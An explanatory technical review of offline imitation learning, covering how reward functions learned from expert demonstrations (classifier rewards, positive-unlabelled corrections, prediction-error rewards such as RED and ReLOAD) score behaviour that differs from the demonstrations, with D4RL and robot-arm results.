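# Rewards learned from expert demonstrations and good behaviour outside the data, in offline imitation

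## What is offline imitation, and what is the learned reward for?

In offline imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recorded behaviour, without a reward signal or any chance to practise. The recordings usually consist of a few demonstrations by an expert and a much larger set of other attempts whose quality nobody has labelled. The approach suits robots and other machines on which practice is slow and costly, and tasks that a person can demonstrate more easily than score. One common method uses the demonstrations to work out a numerical score, called the *learned reward*, and grades every step in the larger set with it.

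When a robot arm opens the bottom drawer of a cabinet, the *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper, and how far the drawer is open. The *action* is the command sent to the motors at that moment. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an attempt to its end. A *transition* is a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

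The *reward* is a number given at each step, such as 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, an arm that opens the drawer after 80 steps has a return of about 0.45, and one that needs 160 steps has about 0.20, so discounting favours speed as well as success. In offline imitation, the user still cares whether the drawer opens, but the recordings don't include that reward.

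### Copying the expert

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to give a high probability to the action the expert took in each state the expert visited. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that cloning is widely used in robotics today. The drawer task comes from their experiments, in which human demonstrators stopped for several steps on reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot tell how long the arm has waited, so it learns to wait or move, each with some probability. Under this policy, the arm strayed from the demonstrated behaviour at the handle and ended in states that the training data did not contain.

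*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of why such errors compound. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. One mistake can carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it hasn't been trained to match the expert, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so if each step has a cost of at most 1, the expected extra cost can reach T²ε. If ε is 0.001, that is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

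How bad this gets depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the performance gap between imitator and expert need grow only linearly with T. Their proof assumes a deterministic expert, a class of policies that contains the expert's and uses the same parameters at every time step, and training with the logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that when actions are continuous, as motor commands are, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in use that are exponentially larger, as T grows, than its errors on the expert's data. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The two results are compatible because the earlier proof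 requires the imitator to match the expert more closely than is possible with continuous actions. The negative result applies to every method that learns from expert data alone, however elaborate.

Some changes to the policy help cloning. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.9% for cloned policies that choose one action at a time, and 89.2% for those that commit to a short sequence of actions. So cloning is a serious competitor to learning a reward when demonstrations are plentiful. The case for a learned reward is strongest when demonstrations are scarce but other recordings are plentiful.

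### From demonstrations to labels

A common response to compounding error is to add a large amount of lower-quality data to a few expert trajectories, and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) lists many methods that do so. The added data can include successful attempts, as in an early example by Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. The researchers started from 8,000 recorded attempts at each of four block-handling tasks with a simulated arm, and about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. They moved each success into the set of expert demonstrations with a probability of one in sixteen, left everything else as unlabelled data, and deleted the rewards. Each task then had between 161 and 298 demonstrations, while well over a thousand successful trajectories remained unmarked in the unlabelled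 data.

Cloning has no good way to use such a store. It can copy only the demonstrations, or it can copy everything, including the failures. On the sliding task, Żołna and colleagues got an average return of 181 by cloning the demonstrations and 103 by cloning all the data. On the task of stacking a toy banana, cloning all the data did better, with 210 against 129 for the demonstrations. Which choice is better depends on the quality of the store, which the user does not know.

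Their alternative, called ORIL, has three steps that later methods share:

1. Learn a reward function from the demonstrations, often by comparing them with the unlabelled data.
2. Use that function to label every recorded transition with a number.
3. Train a policy on the labelled data with offline reinforcement learning.

Reward labelling and policy training can be done separately. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, compute all the reward labels before training starts, and any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then use them. Labelling a million transitions took about one minute, and training the policy took about twenty.

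*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as using previously collected data without collecting any more. Many offline algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. They repeatedly move the estimate towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward on this transition plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Each round of updates carries the value of a reward one step further back, to earlier states and actions. The policy then tends to choose actions with high values.

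Because value flows backward, the learned policy can combine the good parts of different recordings, which copying cannot do. Suppose that in one recording the arm glides neatly to the handle, grips it and then lets go. In another, it bumps into the cabinet before reaching the same grip, then pulls the drawer open five steps later. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the open drawer, the gripping state has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The state ten steps before the grip in the neat recording has a value of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, although that recording ended in failure. The policy can therefore take the approach from the first recording and the pull from the second. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this *stitching*, where the learner joins a path from A to B and a path from B to C into a path from A to C. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods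 that imitate whole recorded sequences are weaker at stitching because the full combination may not appear in any single trajectory.

The picture of two crossing paths is a simplification. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own track, with a fly in a room, which almost never does. Recorded robot trajectories are more like the fly's, so joining them depends on a network that gives similar values to similar states. In the paper's experiments, the size of the network mattered more than whether the algorithm passed value backward step by step. The learner in those experiments could practise in a grid world, so the results are only indirect evidence about the offline case.

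Offline reinforcement learning does not always beat cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, show that it can do better on long tasks with noisy or mediocre data, but has no general advantage when the data are purely expert and nothing else is known about the environment. Its value estimates for actions that never appear in the dataset are also guesses, which it cannot correct by trying those actions. Many algorithms therefore keep these estimates deliberately low, a practice known as pessimism.

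In offline imitation, the rewards passed back to earlier steps are the learned labels. If the labels on the clumsy recording's final pull are low, the grip gets little value from that pull, and nothing leads the algorithm to join the two pieces.

### Behaviour outside the demonstrations

Two terms help to say where the labels matter. The *occupancy* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each state and action. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, define it with discounting, as

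d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's expected return is the average reward under its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy gets the expert's return, whatever the true reward is. This is the main justification for rewarding resemblance to the expert. The converse does not hold, since two policies can open a drawer equally well while sharing hardly any states on the way.

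The *support* of a distribution or dataset is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that it covers. A few demonstrations have a small support, and the unlabelled data has a wider one. An *off-expert trajectory* visits states or takes actions that are rare or absent in the demonstrations. Most such trajectories in a mixed dataset are probably useless for the task. An off-expert trajectory is useful if it does well at the true task or leads back to states where the expert's behaviour is known. This can happen in three different ways.

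Good behaviour outside the expert demonstrations may take another route to the goal. If every demonstration brings the gripper to the handle from the right, an approach from the left differs from the demonstrations for most of its length but opens the drawer just as well. The fewer the demonstrations, the more good solutions they leave out.

The unlabelled data may also contain recoveries from errors, such as a gripper that slips, opens, moves back and takes hold again. A cloned policy needs these examples most, but an expert who never slips doesn't provide them. Ross and colleagues proved that if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, the extra cost can grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the learner performs well in the states it reaches by itself. Their algorithm achieves this by asking the expert what to do in those states. In offline imitation,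 the learner can't ask the expert, so examples of recovery have to come from the unlabelled data.

Finally, the behaviour may be better than the expert's. For example, an arm that pulls as soon as it has a secure grip, without pausing as the demonstrators did, opens the drawer sooner. Demonstrators are often competent but not optimal, and offline reinforcement learning with true rewards can improve on the policies that produced its data. A reward label that measures only closeness to the demonstrations does not reward this improvement.

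### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and recorded datasets that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. In its most used tasks, three simple robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, have to run forward. Others involve a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot hand, and a robot arm in a kitchen. One of the kitchen datasets contains no trajectory that completes the whole task, so a learner has to combine parts of the recorded trajectories.

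To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues convert returns to a normalised score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

Random actions score 0 and a reference expert scores 100, though a policy can score higher than the expert. For the running robots, the expert is a policy trained through practice with ordinary reinforcement learning. Dataset names describe where the data came from. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of the expert's performance according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table gives Hopper scores from *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) for cloning and for an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that had the true rewards.

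| Dataset | Contents | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | a million steps from the half-trained policy | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | everything recorded in training up to the medium level | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 52.3 | 103.7 |

The gap is widest when the data mixes good and bad behaviour. Stitching may not explain the whole gap, because favouring the better trajectories in a mixed dataset also raises the score. In both cases the algorithm needs rewards that distinguish good steps from bad ones, and in offline imitation a learned reward has to provide them.

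D4RL has no separate demonstrations, so Dong and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues before them, use the trajectory with the highest true return in each dataset as the single demonstration and strip the rewards from the rest. Luo and colleagues describe this as a convenience for evaluation, since in practice the demonstrations can come from elsewhere. On a medium dataset, the "expert" is therefore the best run of a half-trained policy. Because the demonstration is always the best trajectory in its dataset, these tests contain no complete examples of behaviour better than the expert's. The demonstration also comes from the same source as the other data, which probably makes resemblance to it a better guide to success than it would be with, for example, a human demonstrator and a dataset of robot trials.

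### Resemblance and success

Commonly used learned rewards measure similarity to the expert. Dong and colleagues describe the strategy as rewarding states or trajectory segments that resemble the expert's and penalising those that deviate. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, object that this assumes a positive correlation between similarity and true reward, although the best behaviour may be diverse and far from a handful of demonstrations. Their own method has a language model write reward functions as code, but it still uses the expert as the standard. It prefers functions that rank the expert's trajectory above noisy copies of it and, within a small tolerance, at least as high as every trajectory in the dataset.

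A user who wants a drawer opened cares about resemblance to the expert only if it helps open the drawer. The two aims coincide on the demonstrations, but fitting a reward to that data doesn't ensure that they coincide elsewhere. It is an open question whether the learned reward still ranks a new route, a recovery or an improvement above a failure when all of them look unlike the expert.

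## What does a classifier trained on expert and other data reward?

A common way to learn a reward is to train a classifier, a network that tells expert data from other data. The reward for a state is the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the state looks like those in the demonstrations. The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. In GAIL, a policy is trained by acting in the environment, while a classifier, also called a discriminator, is trained to distinguish the policy's attempts from the expert's. ORIL, the method of Żołna and colleagues, applies the idea to a fixed dataset, using recorded attempts instead of new ones.

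ORIL's classifier R(s) looks only at the state, so an action earns reward through the state that follows it. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = E_expert[−log R(s)] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R(s))],

where E is the average over all states in a dataset. The first term is small when R is close to 1 on the demonstrations, and the second is small when R is close to 0 on the unlabelled data. Both averages count equally, whatever the size of the datasets. The sliding task has 189 demonstrations and 7,811 other attempts of the same length, so each demonstration state has about 40 times the weight of an unlabelled state.

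### The best possible classifier

Let pE(s) be the share of demonstration steps spent in state s, and pU(s) the share of unlabelled steps spent there. If the classifier can set its output d(s) separately for every state, the part of the loss that depends on this output is

−pE(s) log d(s) − pU(s) log(1 − d(s)).

The slope of this expression is −pE(s)/d(s) + pU(s)/(1 − d(s)). It is zero when pU(s)·d(s) = pE(s)·(1 − d(s)), which gives

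d(s) = pE(s) / (pE(s) + pU(s)).

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use the same formula for state-action pairs. The formula can be written as d = w/(1 + w), where w = pE/pU is the density ratio, so the reward depends only on how much more often a state appears in the expert data than in the other data. The table applies the formula to the drawer task, using invented shares.

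| State | Share of demonstrations | Share of unlabelled data | Reward d |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving towards the handle from the right | 3% | 9% | 0.25 |
| gripping the handle | 8% | 2% | 0.80 |
| drawer open | 4% | 1% | 0.80 |
| moving towards the handle from the left | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| pulling at the wrong drawer | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The reward is 0 wherever the expert never went, so the useful approach from the left gets no more reward than pulling at the wrong drawer.

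The reward is also lower at expert states that are common in the unlabelled data. The approach from the right appears in every demonstration, but its reward is only 0.25 because many other attempts begin the same way. This is often sensible, since a state that occurs in both successes and failures is weak evidence of success. But the reward would be just as low if all those other attempts had opened the drawer.

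A trajectory that differs from the expert's can still earn reward in states that the expert also visited. If the arm comes from the left and ends up gripping the handle as the expert did, it receives a reward of 0.80 from there on, and offline reinforcement learning can pass some of that value back to the approach. The arm earns nothing if it holds the handle in a way that the expert never did, even if the drawer opens.

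### Good states with the wrong label

Training treats every unlabelled state as a negative example, including those from successful attempts, which are called *false negatives*. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains how they harm GAIL. At first the policy always fails, so every successful attempt is the expert's, and the classifier can reliably reward success. As the policy improves, training labels its successes as negatives. The classifier can then reduce its loss only by using details of the demonstrations that may have nothing to do with the task, and the policy's successes can end up with rewards as low as its failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) describes a related problem, in which the classifier separates expert from policy so easily that the reward is low whatever the policy does.

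In offline imitation, the unlabelled data may contain successes from the beginning. How much harm they do depends on whether they resemble the demonstrations. Suppose that a share η of the unlabelled steps is distributed exactly like the demonstrations, and that the rest come from failures, which visit state s with share pF(s). Then pU = η·pE + (1 − η)·pF, and the best classifier is

d = pE / ((1 + η)·pE + (1 − η)·pF).

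With η = 0.25, a state that only successful attempts reach gets a reward of 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1. The range of rewards shrinks, but the order of the states stays the same, so states that successful attempts visit more often than failed ones still get more. As η approaches 1, the reward approaches one half everywhere the expert goes and no longer distinguishes those states. So with unlimited data and hidden successes that look like the demonstrations, false negatives are a fairly mild problem.

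Real datasets are finite, and two camera images are almost never identical, so a recorded state usually belongs to either the demonstrations or the unlabelled data, but not both. For these states, the formula gives 1 to every demonstration state and 0 to every unlabelled state. An unlabelled attempt that stacks the toy banana therefore gets the same reward as one that drops it. Żołna and colleagues call this labelling *flat rewards*. Flat rewards minimise the cross-entropy loss, and a network large enough to memorise the data can produce them.

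A classifier reward is therefore useful only if the network does not fit its training labels perfectly. It has to give high rewards to unlabelled states that resemble the demonstrations, even though training treats those states as negatives. The fixes in ORIL and later methods either change the loss or make memorisation harder.

### Correcting the loss

Positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for classification problems in which only positive examples have labels, changes the loss. The starting point is the loss that one would use if someone had marked the failures:

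η·E_expert[−log R] + (1 − η)·E_failures[−log(1 − R)],

where η is the proportion of successes. The failures are unknown, but the unlabelled data are a mixture of successes and failures. If the successes are distributed like the demonstrations, then

E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] = η·E_expert[−log(1 − R)] + (1 − η)·E_failures[−log(1 − R)].

Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives the average over failures in terms of data that the learner has. Substituting it into the original loss gives

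η·E_expert[−log R] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η·E_expert[−log(1 − R)].

The last term subtracts the penalty that hidden successes add to the unlabelled average. At a single state, −log R now has weight η·pE and −log(1 − R) has weight pU − η·pE. The best output is therefore d = η·pE/pU, as long as this is at most 1. If η is correct, a state that only successes reach gets the full reward of 1 again.

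If η is too large, the weight pU − η·pE in this correction can be negative at some states, and there the loss can fall without limit as the output approaches 1. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 in all their experiments, although only about a quarter of the attempts in their robot data succeeded. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, point out that the estimated loss on failures should never be negative and that ignoring this can lead to overfitting. Their method, TAILO, keeps this estimate from falling below zero.

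A more basic limit is that the corrected formula still gives 0 for behaviour outside the demonstrations, where pE is 0. The derivation assumes that the hidden successes are distributed like the demonstrations. If every demonstration approaches from the right, a successful approach from the left breaks this assumption, and the corrected loss counts it as a failure with full weight. The assumption held in the robot experiments with ORIL because the researchers had drawn the demonstrations at random from the successful attempts.

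The correction can still help off-expert states indirectly. The subtracted term raises the classifier's output at the demonstrations, and if the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, the increase spreads to nearby states. How far it spreads depends on the network and the training.

### Making memorisation harder

ORIL uses two general measures to keep the classifier from memorising its training data. One is data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of the images so that it cannot rely on recognising each one. The other is to split the unlabelled data in half and train the classifier on only one half, while the policy learns from all of it. Half of the unlabelled states then receive their rewards from a classifier that was not trained on them as negatives.

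Żołna and colleagues also tested a more specific method, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning). It targets features that separate the two datasets but are irrelevant to the task, such as a difference in lighting. In the first ten observations of an attempt, the robot has not yet done anything meaningful, so the classifier should be unable to distinguish an expert's attempt from another. TRAIL collects these early observations from both datasets into *constraint sets*. If the classifier gives the early expert observations a higher average reward than the early unlabelled ones, training subtracts the cross-entropy loss on the constraint sets from the main loss. This makes the classifier worse at separating the early observations, which pushes it to drop the features it used to separate them. The constraint covers only ten of the 400 steps in a robot attempt, so the classifier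 can still give a lower reward to a different route later on.

The classifier can also be inaccurate because there are few expert demonstrations. Yoon and Seo note that a severe imbalance between expert and other data biases the classifier's decision boundary, and that a small expert dataset makes estimates of the density ratio unreliable. They estimate the density of each dataset separately, by fitting a cloned policy and a clustering of the states to it, and add a penalty that pulls the classifier towards the resulting ratio. With a million supplementary demonstrations and varying numbers of expert demonstrations, their classifier trained faster and more stably than the standard version, especially when expert data were scarce. However, its target is still pE/(pE + pU), so a better fit brings the reward closer to 0 where the expert never went.

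### What the repairs added in ORIL

Żołna and colleagues compared the repairs by training the same offline reinforcement learning algorithm on different reward labels. The true reward in their robot tasks is 1 for each step in which the task is solved, so the highest possible return is 400. They trained each version three times from different random starts and averaged its return over the second half of training. The table gives the means on two of the four tasks, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

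| Reward labels or method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |
| Classifier with augmentation and split data | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| The same, with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| The same, with TRAIL instead | 224 ± 19 | 178 ± 25 |
| True rewards | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 ± 5 | 129 ± 7 |
| Cloning all data | 103 ± 2 | 210 ± 12 |

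On Slide, the general measures against memorisation made the largest difference. They closed about 45% of the gap between flat and true rewards, and positive-unlabelled learning closed another 16%. But without positive-unlabelled learning or TRAIL, the classifier reward did no better than cloning the demonstrations.

Flat rewards did far less damage on Stack Banana, where training with them worked as well as cloning all the data. Stack Banana's dataset probably had more successful attempts than Slide's, because it has 298 demonstrations to Slide's 189 and each success had the same chance of becoming a demonstration. ORIL's policy update is a form of cloning that leaves out actions with low estimated values, so a reward that filters badly can still produce a decent policy when much of the data is good.

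TRAIL was the best repair on Slide, though its lead was well within the spread of the runs. It was the worst on Stack Banana, where its returns were lower than those with flat rewards. Positive-unlabelled learning was more consistent, and Żołna and colleagues made it the default, but its returns were still 98 and 43 points lower than those with true rewards. Mislabelled successes may explain part of this gap, but the experiment cannot show how much, because it compares policies' returns, not the labels on individual attempts.

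Two further tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. In the first, the researchers doubled the datasets of four tasks by adding attempts from poor policies. The formula for d suggests that such additions need not hurt the reward, because the added failures make successes a smaller share of the unlabelled data. ORIL's return rose or stayed level on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two, while cloning all the data got worse on all four.

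The second test varied how many of the best attempts served as demonstrations, from a tenth to all of them. ORIL did about equally well throughout, even though a tenth often meant fewer than ten demonstrations. This suggests that a learned reward can be useful even when the expert demonstrations cover few states and actions. But the demonstrations were again a random sample of the good attempts, so the good attempts not used as demonstrations probably looked much like them.

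### Hidden successes in later tests

Yan and colleagues tested positive-unlabelled learning on D4RL tasks, with TAILO's more elaborate two-step version:

1. Train a first classifier with the corrected loss, and give each unlabelled trajectory the average log-odds of its states, log(d/(1 − d)).
2. Take the 80% of trajectories with the lowest averages as safe negatives, and train a second classifier to tell the demonstrations from these.

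The second classifier no longer trains on the most expert-like trajectories as negatives. But a successful trajectory that looks unlike the demonstration can still rank in the lowest 80% and be treated as a safe negative. This seldom matters in the running tasks, because each dataset combined 40 expert trajectories with a million steps of random actions, so expert data made up less than 5% of it.

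TAILO differs from ORIL in how it trains its classifier, in using the log-odds as the reward, and in getting a policy from the labels by weighting a cloning loss instead of running offline reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues compared eight combinations of these choices. The method of getting a policy mattered most, and the version of positive-unlabelled learning mattered least. All four combinations with offline reinforcement learning did badly, and better classifier training barely changed their results. At least in these tests, much of ORIL's trouble came from learning values rather than from the reward labels.

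Yan and colleagues show two cases in which TAILO succeeded with positive-unlabelled learning but clearly failed without it. In the first, the demonstration of a hopping robot kept only its first and last 50 steps. In the second, the demonstration came from a HalfCheetah robot with a much shorter torso than the one in the unlabelled data. ORIL's simpler version of the technique also failed in the second case.

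Of these tests, the one with the mismatched robot comes closest to the problem of off-expert trajectories, because good running by the normal robot looks different from the demonstration. Here Yan and colleagues also used the corrected loss in the second step. They argue that this moves the classifier's boundary further from the demonstrations, so that it includes more of the good unlabelled data. Their result is evidence that a classifier can reward useful behaviour that the expert never showed, if that behaviour is similar enough to the demonstrations. But the rest of the unlabelled data was mostly random flailing, which is easy to distinguish from running.

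How quickly the classifier's output can change between nearby states also matters. TAILO limits this with a Lipschitz penalty. Without the penalty, the average score of the expert trajectories in the unlabelled HalfCheetah data grew without bound, and performance was much worse. With it, those expert trajectories scored higher on average than the random ones. The expert trajectories came from the same dataset as the demonstration, so this result gives little evidence of how the classifier would score successful trajectories that look different.

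Work on language models has measured more directly how a classifier scores successes that differ from the expert's. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One version treats all expert solutions as positive and all of the model's own solutions as negative. Another also treats a model's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, whatever its reasoning. With a small model, this change raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. The chance that a correct solution scored above an incorrect one rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt rose from 31% to 56%. The setting is not offline, because the model generated new solutions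 during training. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which a robot recording may not include. Still, the comparison shows how much less accurate a reward can be when training treats correct but different solutions as failures.

### Data of graded quality

Many tests of offline imitation mix expert trajectories with random ones. In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unrealistic, because a robot that collects its own data will produce attempts of every quality in between. They trained cloned policies on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and recorded 1,000 attempts with each, which gave datasets ranging from poor to nearly expert. The expert demonstrations contained states but no actions. They compared a classifier reward, trained with ORIL's plain cross-entropy loss, with flat rewards of 1 for expert data and 0 for everything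 else.

On the graded D4RL data, the classifier reward performed nearly as well as an algorithm that had the true rewards in the Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d tasks, across the whole range of data quality. None of the methods did well on Hopper. A policy cloned from a moderate number of demonstrations visits many of the expert's states but strays from others, so the density ratio can partly reward its attempts.

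Flat rewards also did well on Ant and HalfCheetah, which seems to contradict the ORIL results. This may be because the method estimates the value of states from a mixture of expert and other data. When similar states appear in both, the value network averages their rewards of 1 and 0. If the mixture is half expert data, the average is pE/(pE + pU), which is the output of the best classifier, so no separate classifier is needed. ORIL's flat-reward test used images and a different algorithm, and its networks may have averaged less.

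The classifier did worse on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 human demonstrations each. Flat rewards improved on the recorded behaviour in most of these tasks, while the classifier reward did not. Bloesch and colleagues caution that success rates are a coarse measure, since a policy can become more like the expert without succeeding more often. But they used the same measure for flat rewards, so its coarseness does not explain the difference. Perhaps the classifier detected traces of human control that the robot's own attempts lacked, as in the false-negative problem, but the experiments did not test this.

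On mixtures of expert and random data, both kinds of reward did worse than cloning the mixture. Bloesch and colleagues suggest that the learned values did not differ enough between good and bad actions where expert and random behaviour diverge. Even when a classifier can easily tell random behaviour from expert behaviour, the policy still has to choose the right action from small differences in value.

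## What do rewards learned from expert data alone pay elsewhere?

A classifier needs data to compare the demonstrations with, and that data may contain unlabelled successes. Some methods avoid this by fitting the reward to the expert data alone. These methods never treat a success as a failure during training, but they also have no examples of what the reward should be away from the demonstrations.

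Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, start from an idealised case in which the expert always takes the same action in a given state and there are only a few possible actions. The reward is designed to be low away from the expert, with 1 for every state-action pair in the expert's support and 0 for every other pair. A learner that can practise with this reward will end up copying the expert exactly.

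A real method has only a limited number of expert examples, so a network has to extrapolate from them. Where training doesn't constrain the network, the reward could be low or high for no good reason. Whether such a reward undervalues off-expert trajectories therefore depends on what lowers it away from the data, and how far from the data that effect extends.

### Prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity

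The all-or-nothing reward fails when actions are continuous, because a learner almost never finds the expert's exact motor command by chance, and every other command looks equally bad. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted a graded score. Their method, RED, adapts a technique called random network distillation:

1. Create a *target network* with random weights and never train it. It turns each state-action pair into a vector of arbitrary numbers.
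2. Train a second network, the *predictor*, to produce the same vectors for the pairs in the demonstrations.
3. For any pair, measure the squared distance between the two outputs, L(s, a).
4. Set the reward to exp(−σL(s, a)), choosing σ so that most demonstration pairs get a reward close to 1.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor trains only on expert data, so it should match them there and do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Random network distillation was originally a way to encourage exploration, where a large error marks a new state worth visiting. RED instead lowers the reward when the error is large.

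Wang and colleagues justify the idea with kernel methods, which describe each input by a list of features and fit functions that are linear in those features. The simplest function that fits the expert data captures only the part of the target that lies in directions the data cover. Its error is zero inside the expert's support and depends elsewhere on the part of the input's features that lies outside those directions. The error outside the support can still be zero by coincidence, but comparing many random targets makes this unlikely, which is one reason to give the target network many outputs.

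The guarantee does not fully carry over to neural networks. Wang and colleagues note that a powerful enough training procedure could get the predictor to match the target everywhere, which would make the error 0 and the reward 1 for all behaviour. Ordinary gradient training did not do this in their experiments, but RED's reward is low away from the data only because the predictor generalises badly.

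RED did well on a simulated driving task with a single human demonstration. Policies trained with its reward drove an average distance of 4,825 without a collision on a track of 7,485, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL. RED's reward was close to zero in collisions and near-collisions, which the human driver had avoided. Unfamiliar states in this task were often dangerous, so a low reward was appropriate. The test does not show whether a safe manoeuvre that the driver never made would also have received a low reward.

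Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, apply the same idea to offline imitation. Their method, ReLOAD, uses pairs of successive states, so the demonstrations don't need to include actions. The predictor trains on the expert transitions for 100 steps, or only 10 on the robot-hand tasks. ReLOAD then computes the prediction error L for every transition in the unlabelled data and converts it to a reward of α·exp(−βL). Chaudhary and Behera call this conversion *squashing* because it keeps all rewards between 0 and α. With their usual settings of α = 10 and β = 5, the rewards are as follows.

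| Prediction error L | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.51 |
| 0.1 | 6.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.0005 |

This is a *peaked reward*, one that is highest where the expert data are dense and falls quickly away from them. Squashing preserves the order of the transitions but gives unfamiliar ones almost the same reward. If a useful approach to the drawer from the left had an error of 1 and a pull at the wrong drawer had an error of 2, both would get almost no reward.

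The steepness made little difference in Chaudhary and Behera's tests. They also tried β = 0.5, at which an error of 1 leaves 61% of the maximum reward. On six HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, the normalised scores differed by at most four points between the two settings. But the expert trajectory was again the best one in each dataset, so good behaviour in the rest of the data may have been similar enough to it to earn high rewards at either setting.

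### What ReLOAD's theorem proves

Chaudhary and Behera support their reward with a theorem about the average prediction error. Let μ be the average error on expert transitions. The unlabelled data cover everything in the expert's support and something more, and the theorem makes two further assumptions:

- Within the expert's support, the average error on the unlabelled data is also μ.
- Outside that support, there is a set of transitions S, with a positive share of the unlabelled data, on which the average error is greater than μ.

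The conclusion is that the average error over all the unlabelled data is greater than μ. To prove it, Chaudhary and Behera write this average as

p·μ + (1 − p)·m,

where p is the share of unlabelled transitions inside the expert's support and m is the average error outside it. The sum exceeds μ only if m does. They infer that m exceeds μ from the second assumption, on the grounds that errors outside S cannot be negative.

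That inference is mistaken. Suppose μ is 0.1, S makes up a tenth of the transitions outside the support, and the average error is 0.5 on S and 0 on the rest. Both assumptions hold, but m is only 0.05, so the overall average is below μ. The theorem is correct if S is the whole region outside the support, but then it assumes most of what it was supposed to show, that unfamiliar transitions have larger errors on average.

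Even the corrected theorem only compares averages. A recovery from a slip and a pull at the wrong drawer can both lie outside the expert's support, and the theorem holds whichever gets the higher reward. The benchmark scores are better evidence for ReLOAD than its theorem. They total 733 on nine running datasets, compared with 692 with true rewards.

### Putting negative examples back

Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, argue that RED fails to capture the expert's distribution in practice because it learns its reward entirely offline and only from positive examples. Training reduces the prediction error on expert data but leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere.

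Their own method keeps the two networks and adds a term to the loss. If h(x) is the prediction error, training minimises

E_expert[h(x)] − E_learner[h(x)].

This lowers the error on expert data and raises it on the data the learner collects during practice. The method also limits how quickly h can change between nearby inputs. With a limit of 1, the lowest possible loss is the negative of the *earth mover's distance* between the expert and learner distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability. The reward is exp(−h), so it is high for expert data and low for the learner's.

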